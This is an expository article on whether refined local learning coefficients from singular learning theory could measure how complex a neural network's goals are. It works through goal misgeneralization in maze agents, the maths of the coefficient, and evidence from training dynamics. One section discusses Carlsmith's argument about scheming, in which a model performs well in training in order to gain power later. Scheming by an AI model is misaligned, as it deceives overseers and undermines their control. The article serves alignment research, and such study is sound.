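# Refined local learning coefficients as a measure of the complexity of a network's goals

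## What does it mean to ask how complex a network's goal is?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly a task constrains the internal settings of a neural network trained on it. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings give the same behaviour. Refined versions apply to one part of a network, one kind of data, or both at once. Researchers have used them to track how components of language models take on different roles during training. In principle, they could also measure the complexity of a network's goals separately from the complexity of its capabilities. The closest study of goals so far, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), applied the coefficient to the whole network of a small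 game-playing agent and left the refined versions to future work.

A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on its examples. The examples come from a data distribution, which determines what kinds of input appear and how often. The same weights can have a low loss on one distribution and a high loss on another. Language models learn to predict text, and most contain many attention heads, small units that each carry information from earlier words in a passage to later ones. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward, a number the designers attach to the outcomes they want.

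A goal here means whatever the trained agent's behaviour steers towards, including in situations it never met in training. This goal may differ from the reward, which the designers specify.

### The mouse that went to the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in computer-generated mazes. In every training maze, the cheese was in the upper right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese in random places, the agent still navigated the mazes well, but it went to the upper right corner instead of the cheese.

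This is goal misgeneralization: an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the designers wrote the intended objective, $R$, and the reward that the agent appears to optimise the behavioural objective, $R'$. To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did. One explanation treats the agent as pursuing some reward function, the other as a device that blindly follows some fixed rule $d$:

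$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

The two $\eta$ terms are priors, the weights given to each candidate goal or rule before observing the behaviour. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average. In a grid small enough to compute both quantities, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a negative log probability of 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device (lower means more probable). A policy that had memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere had values of 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so its behaviour was more probable under the device explanation.

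The definition distinguishes a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but it takes the prior over goals, $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$, as given. In the grid, the only candidate goals were the accessible squares, with one reward function for each, so the question of which goal was simpler hardly arose. Langosco and colleagues concede that it is hard to define a useful prior over objectives in larger environments. Any view about which goals are simple, and therefore likely, would have to be part of this prior.

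In training, a mouse that seeks the corner and a mouse that seeks the cheese earn the same reward, so the training data doesn't determine which goal the network learns. Langosco and colleagues hold that the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a model and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others. They suggest that a stand-in for the intended goal may be easier to learn because it uses features that are simpler or that the model favours, or because it is rewarded more often. Elliott and colleagues read them as mainly suggesting a bias towards simplicity. That reading fits the maze, since both goals are rewarded once per maze in training, at the same square. The frequency of reward matters more in another experiment, where an agent rewarded only for opening chests learned to hoard keys.

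Better training data can overcome the bias. In CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level and got an agent that coped with coins anywhere. The maze agent's bias was harder to overcome and could outweigh some loss of reward. As the researchers enlarged the region around the corner where cheese could appear, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location had become less reliable.

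### The simplicity argument about goals

According to the general argument, several goals fit the training data about equally well, and training favours simpler solutions among those that perform about equally well. The agent is therefore more likely to end up with the simpler goal, whether or not the designers intended it.

People who worry about advanced AI have put a good deal of weight on this. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines it in connection with scheming, in which a model performs well in training as a means of gaining power later. A very wide range of long-term goals could motivate such a strategy, so training would have a wide range in which to find a simple one. Carlsmith discusses a toy calculation by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that splits the complexity of a model into parts:

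$$C(\text{model}) = C(\text{world model}) + C(\text{optimisation procedure}) + C(\text{goal}).$$

If rival models share the same world model and optimisation procedure, any difference in their total complexity is a difference in the complexity of their goals. Measuring the complexity of each whole network would then be enough to compare their goals' complexity.

Carlsmith doubts that the terms cancel. A schemer has to work out when to cooperate and when to defect, which may take up parameters that an honest model does not need. More basically, he contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, where a general-purpose engine pursues whatever goal is put in a slot, with a "messy" kind, where heuristics, desires and skills grow together. His example is two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work. The other is an animal-rights advocate who wants the wages for charity, and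 he will probably do the job worse because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. His goal is not a separate part that could be swapped out while the rest of him stayed the same.

The mouse example has a milder form of the problem. A network must recognise cheese to seek it, but doesn't need to do so to seek the corner. The cheese detector could be considered part of the goal or part of perception. A single number for the whole network covers the detector as well as seeing walls and planning routes, so a higher total could come from any of them. The same ambiguity appears in a forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, which describes an agent that earns reward for chopping trees in a world where trees regrow faster when more are standing. At first the agent chops any tree it finds, but later it chops only when more than six trees remain. The post describes this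 as a move from simple behaviour to a more complex goal. It could equally be described as the same goal, getting wood, pursued with a better understanding of how trees regrow. A rise in total complexity would fit both descriptions.

A network also may not have one goal to measure. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, where the coin had been in training. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

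The premise that training favours simplicity also needs qualifying. Carlsmith's preferred argument for it is that a solution using fewer parameters leaves the rest free for other tasks. But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of more than 1,000 agents, found a case where the choice of goal was arbitrary. The agents located their target through a particular colour channel, and retraining them with only the random seed changed could change which object they preferred. A preference for simplicity doesn't determine which goal an agent learns when the goals are about equally simple. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who also worked on the study by Elliott and colleagues, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that nobody systematically understands the inductive bias of gradient descent, the standard training method.

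### Three things "complexity of the goal" can mean

The argument depends on the word "simpler", and people who use it may have quite different quantities in mind.

The most familiar measure of complexity is description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and one can similarly ask how many lines of code it would take to write down a goal. The answer depends on the language. In English, "reach the cheese" is shorter than "reach the upper right corner". But in a program that reads raw pixels, the corner is just a pair of coordinates, while the cheese requires code to recognise it. Switching languages adds at most a constant to every length, but Carlsmith points out that it is unclear when such constants are small enough to ignore. Here, the constant could determine which of the two goals counts as simpler.

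A second meaning is how much extra machinery a network needs to pursue the goal, given what it already represents. A network that already recognises cheese for some other reason only has to connect the recogniser to its route planning. In this sense, a goal with a very long description can be simple, and the same goal can be more complex in one network than in another. This matters particularly for capable models because, as Carlsmith notes, a model that understands its situation already has the concepts for any of the goals under discussion, including the one its designers intended. The closest he comes to a measure is parameter simplicity, which is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode its algorithm. He leaves open how to count them.

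The third meaning, and the only one the LLC addresses directly, is how much pursuing the goal constrains the weights. If the weights of a cheese-seeking network are nudged in many directions, some nudges make it worse at reaching the cheese and others make no difference. The more the weights can move without hurting performance, the less the goal constrains them and the lower the LLC.

In the simplest models the distinction makes little difference, because the coefficient is half the number of directions in which changing the parameters increases the loss, which is close to counting the parameters in use. That relationship doesn't hold in neural networks. Murfet's *Simple versus Short* (2024) gives an example with computer programs whose symbols the machine may misread. Of two equally long and equally accurate programs, the one that still gives the right answer after a few misreadings has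 the lower coefficient. Murfet notes that the example doesn't directly model a neural network, but it shows that a low coefficient can reflect robustness as well as brevity. A network that pursued a complex goal through redundant, well-protected machinery might therefore appear simple by this measure.

Changing the meaning of "simple" also changes where the difficulty in the argument lies. With description length, it may be easy to agree that one goal is simpler than another and hard to show that training cares. With the LLC it is the other way round. Singular learning theory proves, under certain conditions, that an idealised Bayesian learner with enough data prefers the solution with the lower coefficient when two solutions perform equally well. What nobody can assume is that the corner, or any other goal that strikes people as simple, has the lower coefficient. Carlsmith warns against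 defining "simpler" as "more probable beforehand", since the claim that training favours simple goals then becomes true by definition. The LLC escapes that charge only if researchers can measure it for particular goals and find that it sometimes disagrees with what they expected. (Whether gradient descent behaves like the Bayesian learner is a separate open problem, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge.)

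### Four tests for a measure

To serve as a measure of goal complexity, a coefficient would have to pass four tests.

1. It differs between equally capable networks with different goals. Agents that share a training procedure and differ only in their random seed, like those in the colour and shape study, come close to the matched pairs this needs. But a preference for one colour channel may be exactly as complex as a preference for another, and a good measure should then give equal values. The pairs that count are those where there is some independent reason to think one goal more complex.

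2. It stays put when capability changes and the goal does not. A mouse that learns to handle larger mazes while still heading for the cheese should keep its score. The whole-model coefficient gives some cause for worry here, since in the gridworld of Elliott and colleagues it drifted downwards late in training while the policy barely changed.

3. It is stable under reasonable estimation settings. Researchers cannot compute the coefficient exactly for a large network. They estimate it by sampling weight settings near the trained ones, and they have to choose, among other things, how far the samples may stray. If two goals swap places when a researcher makes a different but equally defensible choice, the ranking is a fact about the settings.

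4. It agrees with interventions on the network. If a refined coefficient singles out certain weights as serving the goal, then altering those weights should change where the agent goes and leave its skill intact. A promising subject is the maze network of Langosco and colleagues, which has 3.5 million parameters. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that it heads for the old corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others, so one set of weights holds both tendencies. Mazes with the cheese away from the corner supply the conflict data, inputs on which two candidate goals call for different actions. A change that sent the mouse to the cheese where it used to go to the corner would count in the coefficient's favour. If the mouse could no longer get through the maze at all, the change would have damaged its route planning, and the coefficient would have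 picked out the wrong weights.

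## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the set of nearly-as-good weight settings shrinks as the standard for "nearly as good" gets stricter. Suppose a trained network's weights $w^*$ are at a local minimum of the loss, so that no small change improves them. The nearby settings whose loss is within a tolerance $t$ of the loss at $w^*$ form a region of $d$-dimensional space, where $d$ is the number of weights, and this region has volume $V(t)$. For small $t$, the volume shrinks by about the same factor each time $t$ is halved. Picking out a region half the size takes one more bit of information, so this shrinkage can be measured in bits, and the LLC is the number of bits per halving of $t$.

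Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, state the definition as a law for the volume as $t$ approaches zero:

$$V(t)=\mathrm{Vol}\{w\in B(w^*): L(w)-L(w^*)<t\}\;\approx\; c\,t^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{t}\right)^{m-1}.$$

Here $L$ is the average loss over the data distribution, $B(w^*)$ is a small ball around $w^*$ in which no parameter setting has a lower loss than $w^*$, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The multiplicity $m$, a whole number, contributes a weaker correction. Watanabe discovered the law for whole models, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of one trained network.

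### Four small cases

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and its loss is $w^2$. The weights whose loss is within $t$ of the minimum lie between $-\sqrt t$ and $\sqrt t$, an interval of length $2t^{1/2}$. Halving $t$ divides this length by $\sqrt 2$, so specifying a weight in the interval takes half a bit more, and the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ is $1/2$.

If the loss is $w^4$, the values of $w$ with loss at most $t$ form an interval of length $2t^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$. This curve is flatter at the bottom than $w^2$, so more values of $w$ remain acceptable as the tolerance $t$ shrinks. In singular learning theory, this freedom to change $w$ without raising the loss is called degeneracy.

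With $d$ weights and loss $w_1^2+\dots+w_d^2$, the settings with loss at most $t$ fill a ball of radius $\sqrt t$. Its volume is proportional to $t^{d/2}$, so $\lambda=d/2$. Each independent quadratic direction contributes half a bit each time $t$ is halved.

The loss $(w_1w_2)^2$ is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the acceptable settings form a cross whose arms widen towards the centre. Within the square where both weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, the area of the cross is

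$$V(t)=4\,t^{1/2}\left(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1t\right).$$

The exponent of $t$ gives $\lambda=1/2$, the same as for a single quadratic weight. The extra logarithm gives a multiplicity of 2. When the tolerance $t$ is one millionth, halving it shrinks the area by about 0.44 bits, and this figure approaches 0.5 as $t$ gets smaller.

More generally, if the loss is a product $w_1^{2k_1}\cdots w_d^{2k_d}$, with every $k_j$ at least 1, the coefficient at the origin is the smallest of the values $1/(2k_j)$, and the multiplicity is the number of weights that attain it. This rule is also useful for many other losses, because a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka shows that near a minimum, a change of coordinates can bring any analytic loss (one that equals a power series around each point) into this form, with an additional factor for how the change stretches volumes.

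The coefficient can also vary between equally good solutions of one model. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero on both axes, but the coefficient is 1/4 on the line $w_2=0$, including the origin, and 1/2 on the rest of the line $w_1=0$. Two networks with identical losses can therefore have different coefficients, which a measure of goal complexity would need to allow.

### Why counting weights or measuring curvature falls short

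In classical statistics, the number of parameters $d$ is a good measure of complexity when the model is regular. In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. The local learning coefficient is then $d/2$ for every solution. Neural networks break both conditions. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing what the network does.

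The next measure to try is the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. The second derivative of $w^4$ is zero at the minimum, so its Hessian there is the same as that of a completely flat loss. Lau and colleagues point out that an older measure of flatness, the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, is undefined if any direction has no curvature.

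Curvature also depends on the units of the parameters. Writing $w=10u$ turns $w^2$ into $100u^2$, and the second derivative rises a hundredfold although the model is the same. The LLC doesn't change, because a smooth, reversible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. This can change $c$ but not the exponent.

The Hessian does provide a floor. Suppose it has rank $r$ at the minimum. In suitable coordinates the excess loss is then

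$$u_1^2+\dots+u_r^2+g(v),\qquad g(v)\ge 0,$$

where $v$ stands for the remaining directions and $g$ has no curvature at the minimum. To keep the total below $t$, the $u$ coordinates must lie in a ball of radius $\sqrt t$. The volume is thus at most a constant times $t^{r/2}$, and $\lambda\ge r/2$. The two are equal if $g$ is zero everywhere nearby, and any rise in $g$, however slow, pushes the coefficient higher. There is a ceiling too. A smooth loss rises no faster than quadratically near a minimum, so a ball with radius proportional to $\sqrt t$ always fits inside the acceptable set, and $\lambda\le d/2$.

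| Loss near the minimum | Weights | Half the Hessian rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $(w_1w_2)^2$, at the crossing | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$, at the crossing | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

### Free energy

The coefficient matters for the simplicity argument because it helps determine which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a spread of initial weight over all possible settings, and multiplies the weight of each setting by the probability it gave to the observed data. The result is the posterior. After $n$ examples with average loss $L_n(w)$, the total posterior weight of a region $U$ around a solution is proportional to

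$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The free energy is $F_n(U)=-\log Z_n(U)$, so the learner favours regions where it is low. For large $n$,

$$F_n(U)= nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

The formula comes from the volume law. The factor $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ nearly eliminates the contribution of settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$. The other settings contribute roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times the volume at tolerance $t=1/n$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

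Its first term is the total loss over all $n$ examples, which grows in proportion to the data. The second term is a penalty for the precision a solution requires. More data makes the tolerance tighter, and a solution with a high coefficient loses volume faster as this happens. This term grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand examples and a million. The multiplicity term is smaller still, and the prior and the constant $c$ are in the remainder, which stays bounded. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the same coefficient also controls how well the Bayesian learner does on new data, where its expected excess error is about $\lambda/n$.

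The formula requires the solution to be at least as degenerate as any equally good setting nearby, and the model to satisfy a technical condition on how much its log-probabilities can vary. This condition holds automatically when the network can represent the true data distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

### When a Bayesian learner changes its mind

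Compare a simple solution with a complex one that fits better. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the extra loss per example of the simple solution and $\Delta\lambda$ the extra LLC of the complex one. If the smaller terms cancel,

$$F_{\text{simple}}-F_{\text{complex}}=n\,\Delta\ell-\Delta\lambda\log n.$$

The learner prefers the simple solution while this is negative. It switches at the sample size $n^*$ where the two costs are equal:

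$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

If $\Delta\lambda=100$ and $\Delta\ell=0.01$, the ratio $\Delta\lambda/\Delta\ell$ is 10,000 and $n^*\approx 117{,}000$, using natural logarithms. (There is a second root just above $n=1$, where the large-sample formula doesn't apply.) At 10,000 examples, the simple solution's extra loss totals 100, but its advantage from having a lower coefficient is 921. At 200,000 examples, the extra loss is 2,000 and the advantage is only about 1,220, so the complex solution is clearly favored. Halving the loss difference to 0.005 slightly more than doubles $n^*$, to about 248,000.

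If the losses are equal, the switch never comes. The odds in favour of the simpler solution are then about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, so with 100,000 examples a difference of just 1 in the coefficient gives odds of 100,000 to one. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference internal model selection. For the mouse in the maze, whose two candidate goals were tied in training, any difference in their coefficients would settle the matter for a Bayesian learner. Moving the cheese in a few training mazes would open a loss gap and make $n^*$ finite. (The mouse learned from reward, so applying the formula to it also requires the extension to reinforcement learning by Elliott and colleagues.)

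### Networks do not learn by Bayesian updating

The main objection is that nobody trains large networks this way. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves one setting of the weights downhill, estimating the slope from small batches of data. It never compares the volumes of two distant regions. The $n$ in the formula is the number of examples, which differs from training time because SGD often goes over one fixed dataset many times. The formula is also a large-sample approximation, and for small $n$ the omitted terms could decide the outcome. Lau and colleagues say that the coefficient's role in inductive bias is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to SGD.

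*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), gives the most direct evidence for a similar trade-off in SGD. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on sequences of input-output pairs. Each sequence had a hidden rule, a vector of eight numbers drawn from a fixed list of $M$ rules, which determined the outputs from the inputs, up to some noise. The network had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs. It can do this by memorising the list and working out which rule applies, or it can use ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule. Memorising always has the lower loss on the training data, but its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

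Carroll and colleagues used the free energy formula to predict three patterns. With few rules, memorising is both more accurate and simpler, so the network should go straight to it. With an intermediate number, memorising is more accurate but more complex, so the network should first approach ridge regression and then leave it. With many rules, memorising improves accuracy so little that the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends. They observed all three patterns. For lists of 16 to 128 rules, performance on unfamiliar rules improved towards that of ridge regression and then got worse as the network specialised. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with $M$ and passed that of ridge regression at roughly the value of $M$ where networks began to approach ridge regression before memorising.

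This is good evidence for the order in which the solutions appear, but much weaker evidence that the formula predicts when a network switches between them. Carroll and colleagues replace $n$ with training steps without a theory of how to convert between them. They were also surprised that the estimated coefficient of the memorising networks stopped rising above 32 rules, which may mean that those networks only partly implemented the memorising solution. With 362 rules or more, the networks never moved away from ridge regression, whereas a Bayesian learner eventually would. Training may have been too short, since $n^*$ grows without limit as the loss gap closes. Carroll and colleagues also consider three other explanations, namely limited capacity, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference, and they leave the question open.

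The LLC can also fall during training, as one study of grokking found. A network groks when it memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly generalises. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied this in two-layer networks that learned to add numbers modulo 53, which works like adding hours on a clock with 53 hours. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC climbed to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new examples rose sharply. The researchers estimated the LLC from the training data alone, and it changed even though accuracy on those data hardly did. A measure of total curvature followed the LLC through the transition, but then rose again while the LLC kept falling.

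Internal model selection predicts a fall in the coefficient at nearly constant loss, but the delay needs another explanation. The dataset was fixed, so the free energy did not change during training, and a Bayesian learner with the same data would have favoured the generalising solution from the start. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the theory only to explain which solution is preferred, and look to the dynamics of SGD to explain the timing.

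Cullen and colleagues' exact formulas also support the explanation less than their measured curves do. For a network with $K$ hidden units and addition modulo $p$, they derive a coefficient of at most $pK/2$ for memorising and a typical value of $K(3p-1)/2$ for generalising. With $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, whereas the explanation requires generalising to have the lower coefficient. The two figures are not comparable, because the first is calculated with the hidden layer fixed and counts only the freedom in the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may use fewer distinct units than it has, which would lower the second figure. The claim that generalising has the lower coefficient therefore depends on the measurements.

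Other work tries to derive the preference from the dynamics of training. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which low-loss regions are the pores. They conclude that where SGD settles locally, its distribution over solutions matches the posterior after an adjustment for how easily SGD can reach each region. To test this, they trained many identical small networks on an artificial dataset of two-dimensional points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the solutions with its share of the posterior. The two distributions differed noticeably before the adjustment and almost coincided after it.

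Several limitations weaken that result. The adjustment includes a length scale that Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose by checking how well the theory fitted the SGD solutions, so some of the agreement comes from tuning. They also approximated the posterior with a noisy form of gradient descent, which is closely related to the method they were testing. The theory assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and it doesn't cover Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

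Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, avoids the problem of sample size by working with a fixed dataset. He studies gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, starting from parameters with zero loss, and asks how the parameters move as the learning rate approaches zero. In the example $w_1^2w_2^4$, his analysis suggests that a network starting on the line where the coefficient is 1/2 wanders along it until it reaches the crossing, then moves onto the line where the coefficient is 1/4 and stays there. For general analytic losses, he finds the same tendency to move towards lower coefficients, which is stronger near more degenerate regions. He has not proved full convergence to the limit he describes. His assumption of equal noise also doesn't hold for real SGD, and networks with non-analytic units would need a separate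 theory.

Consistent with this, Lau and colleagues found that training an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on test images.

On balance, SGD seems to tend towards solutions with lower coefficients when losses are similar, at least in small networks. No result so far converts $n^*$ into a training step, or $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ into the probability that SGD learns one goal rather than another.

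### How close is this to description length?

The term $\lambda\log n$ is itself the length of a message. Suppose a sender wants to transmit $n$ data points to a receiver who has the same network architecture. The sender can first describe a setting of the weights and then use that network's predictions to encode the data more briefly. A rough description of the weights is short but makes the data more expensive to encode. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that there is a code of this kind whose total length exceeds that of the ideal code by

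$$R_n=\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1),$$

provided the network can represent the true distribution exactly. The sender specifies the weights to a tolerance of about $1/n$, and settings that occupy more volume get shorter descriptions.

The learner switches to the complex solution when its better predictions save as many bits as its longer description adds. In the worked example, the complex solution takes about 1,680 more bits to describe at the switching point $n^*$. Its better predictions save 0.01 units of loss on each of 117,000 examples, which also comes to about 1,680 bits.

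Urdshals and colleagues extend the idea to quantization, the practice of storing each weight with fewer bits. By comparing the volume of one grid cell with the volume of acceptable settings, they estimate that a network can tolerate a loss increase of $\epsilon$ if each weight gets about

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\epsilon$$

bits. They present this as an informal argument, and it can be too optimistic, since a cell may have the right volume and the wrong shape. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and $w_2$ is free, a square cell with sides of length $\epsilon^{1/4}$ has about the right area, but $w_1$ needs a precision of $\epsilon^{1/2}$.

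Their experiments nevertheless found a close relationship. They took Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training, and measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated LLC needed finer rounding. Over a large part of training the relationship was nearly linear ($R^2=0.98$), although the fits left out some checkpoints. Since nobody knows the true coefficients of large transformers, this is a useful independent check on the estimates, which come from sampling nearby weights.

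The LLC is only partly like a description length. It is a rate, the number of extra bits needed each time the tolerance is halved, so it leaves out any constant number of bits needed at every tolerance. For example, the losses $w^2$ and $1{,}000{,}000\,w^2$ have the same LLC, though specifying $w$ takes about ten more bits for the second loss at every tolerance.

More importantly for goals, the code charges nothing for what the architecture already contains. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight between 0 and 1:

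$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x).$$

Suppose $f_1$ returns its input and $f_2$ is a huge table of random answers. $f_1$ has far lower Kolmogorov complexity. The model implements $f_1$ at $w=1$, where the squared error grows quadratically, so the coefficient is 1/2. But it implements $f_2$ at $w=0$, where the error grows only as $w^{16}$, so the coefficient is 1/16 and the model is biased towards the random table.

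Lau and colleagues admit that the example is contrived. A real network's weights act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, and they think the coefficient may depend much less on the architecture in real networks. Until someone shows that, a lower LLC for the corner than for the cheese would be a fact about one architecture, and a network that processed the maze differently could reverse it.

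## What changes when only some weights or some data are counted?

In the mouse-and-maze example, a weight-refined LLC could measure how tightly the training mazes constrain one layer of the network. A data-refined LLC could measure how tightly the mazes with the cheese away from the corner constrain the whole network.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced both refinements. They split the weights into a part $V$ that may vary and a part $U$ that stays fixed, so that the trained network is $w^*=(u^*,v^*)$. They also replace the training distribution $q$ with any other distribution $q'$, on which the average loss is $\ell'$. The nearly-as-good settings of $V$ then have volume

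$$\mathrm{vol}(t)=\int_{v\in B,\;|\ell'(u^*,v)-\ell'(u^*,v^*)|<t}dv,$$

where $B$ is a neighbourhood of $v^*$ small enough that no setting in it has a lower $\ell'$ than $v^*$. The refined coefficient is

$$\lambda(w^*;V,q')=-\lim_{t\to 0^+}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)}.$$

The refined LLC is still the number of extra bits needed each time the tolerance is halved, but the bits now specify only the weights in $V$. If $q'=q$, it is the weight-refined LLC. If $V$ contains all the weights, it is the data-refined LLC, and if both hold, it is the ordinary LLC. The fixed weights still take part in the computation, so the coefficient of one layer describes how much freedom that layer has when the other weights are held fixed.

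### Changing the data

Suppose a model predicts a number from two inputs as $ax_1+bx_2$, and the right answer is $a_0x_1+b_0x_2$. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is

$$(a-a_0)^2+(b-b_0)^2,$$

and the coefficient is 1. On data where $x_2$ is always 0, the error is just $(a-a_0)^2$ and the coefficient is 1/2. Refining by weight as well gives 1/2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ on these data. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a similar example, in which part of a component responds to a feature of the context that an artificial dataset never contains.

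The same model can represent the mouse. Let $x_1$ be the direction of the corner and $x_2$ the direction of the cheese, each reduced to a single number. The two are always equal in training, so the data determine only the sum $a+b$. In this model, no measurement on the training mazes can distinguish a corner-seeker with $a=1$ and $b=0$ from a cheese-seeker with $a=0$ and $b=1$. They give the same answers on those mazes, and both have a learning coefficient of 1/2.

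The exact coefficient doesn't depend on how often each kind of input appears, as long as some appear. If $x_2$ is non-zero in only 1% of examples, the error becomes $(a-a_0)^2+0.01(b-b_0)^2$, and the coefficient is still 1. It drops to 1/2 only when $x_2$ is zero in every example. Ji and colleagues state the general rule that two distributions give the same coefficient if the ratio between the probabilities they assign to each input stays between two positive constants. The rule requires that no change to the weights can lower the loss on any single input. Ji and colleagues also point out that estimates can still differ, because an estimate uses a finite tolerance.

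Under the same requirement, restricting the data to a subset can't raise the coefficient. The loss on the subset is at most a constant multiple of the loss on the full data, so any setting of the weights whose loss is within a given tolerance on the full data is within a proportionally larger tolerance on the subset. Wang and colleagues predicted that attention heads that continue repeated sequences would have a higher coefficient on code than on general text, and their estimates matched the prediction. But if the code is a subset of the training text, and the network does as well as it can on every input, the exact coefficient can't be higher on the code. The higher estimates must therefore come from the finite tolerance used in estimation, from the network's imperfections, or from code unlike any in the training text.

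### The parts do not add up

It would be convenient if the weight-refined LLCs of a network's parts summed to the LLC of the whole. Each part would then have a share of the total complexity, and a researcher could ask what share serves the goal. The sum does work when the loss separates into a function of some weights plus a function of the others. It fails in general, as these losses with a minimum at $u=v=0$ show:

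| Loss | Whole | $u$ alone | $v$ alone | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $(uv)^2$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(v+u^2)^2$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

With the loss $(u+v)^2$, an opposite change in $v$ undoes any change in $u$. The acceptable settings form a strip, and the coefficient is 1/2. Freezing either weight prevents this compensation, so each weight alone has the same coefficient as the pair. The mouse model's training loss has this form because its two inputs always agree in training.

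The loss $(uv)^2$ has the opposite problem. If $v$ stays at 0, the loss is 0 for every $u$, so $u$ seems not to matter, and the same is true of $v$ when $u$ stays at 0. Ji and colleagues show how redundancy produces this loss. Suppose a network's output is $a+b-ab$, with both weights equal to 1. Setting either weight to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. If $u=a-1$ and $v=b-1$, the squared error is $(uv)^2$. If a mouse had two cheese detectors and either was enough, each could have a coefficient of 0, even though the mouse would need at least one of them to find the cheese.

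In the last row, the acceptable settings lie along a smooth curve, $v=-u^2$. If $v$ is frozen at 0, the loss is $u^4$ and the learning coefficient for $u$ is 1/4, so freezing a weight here makes the rest of the model more degenerate.

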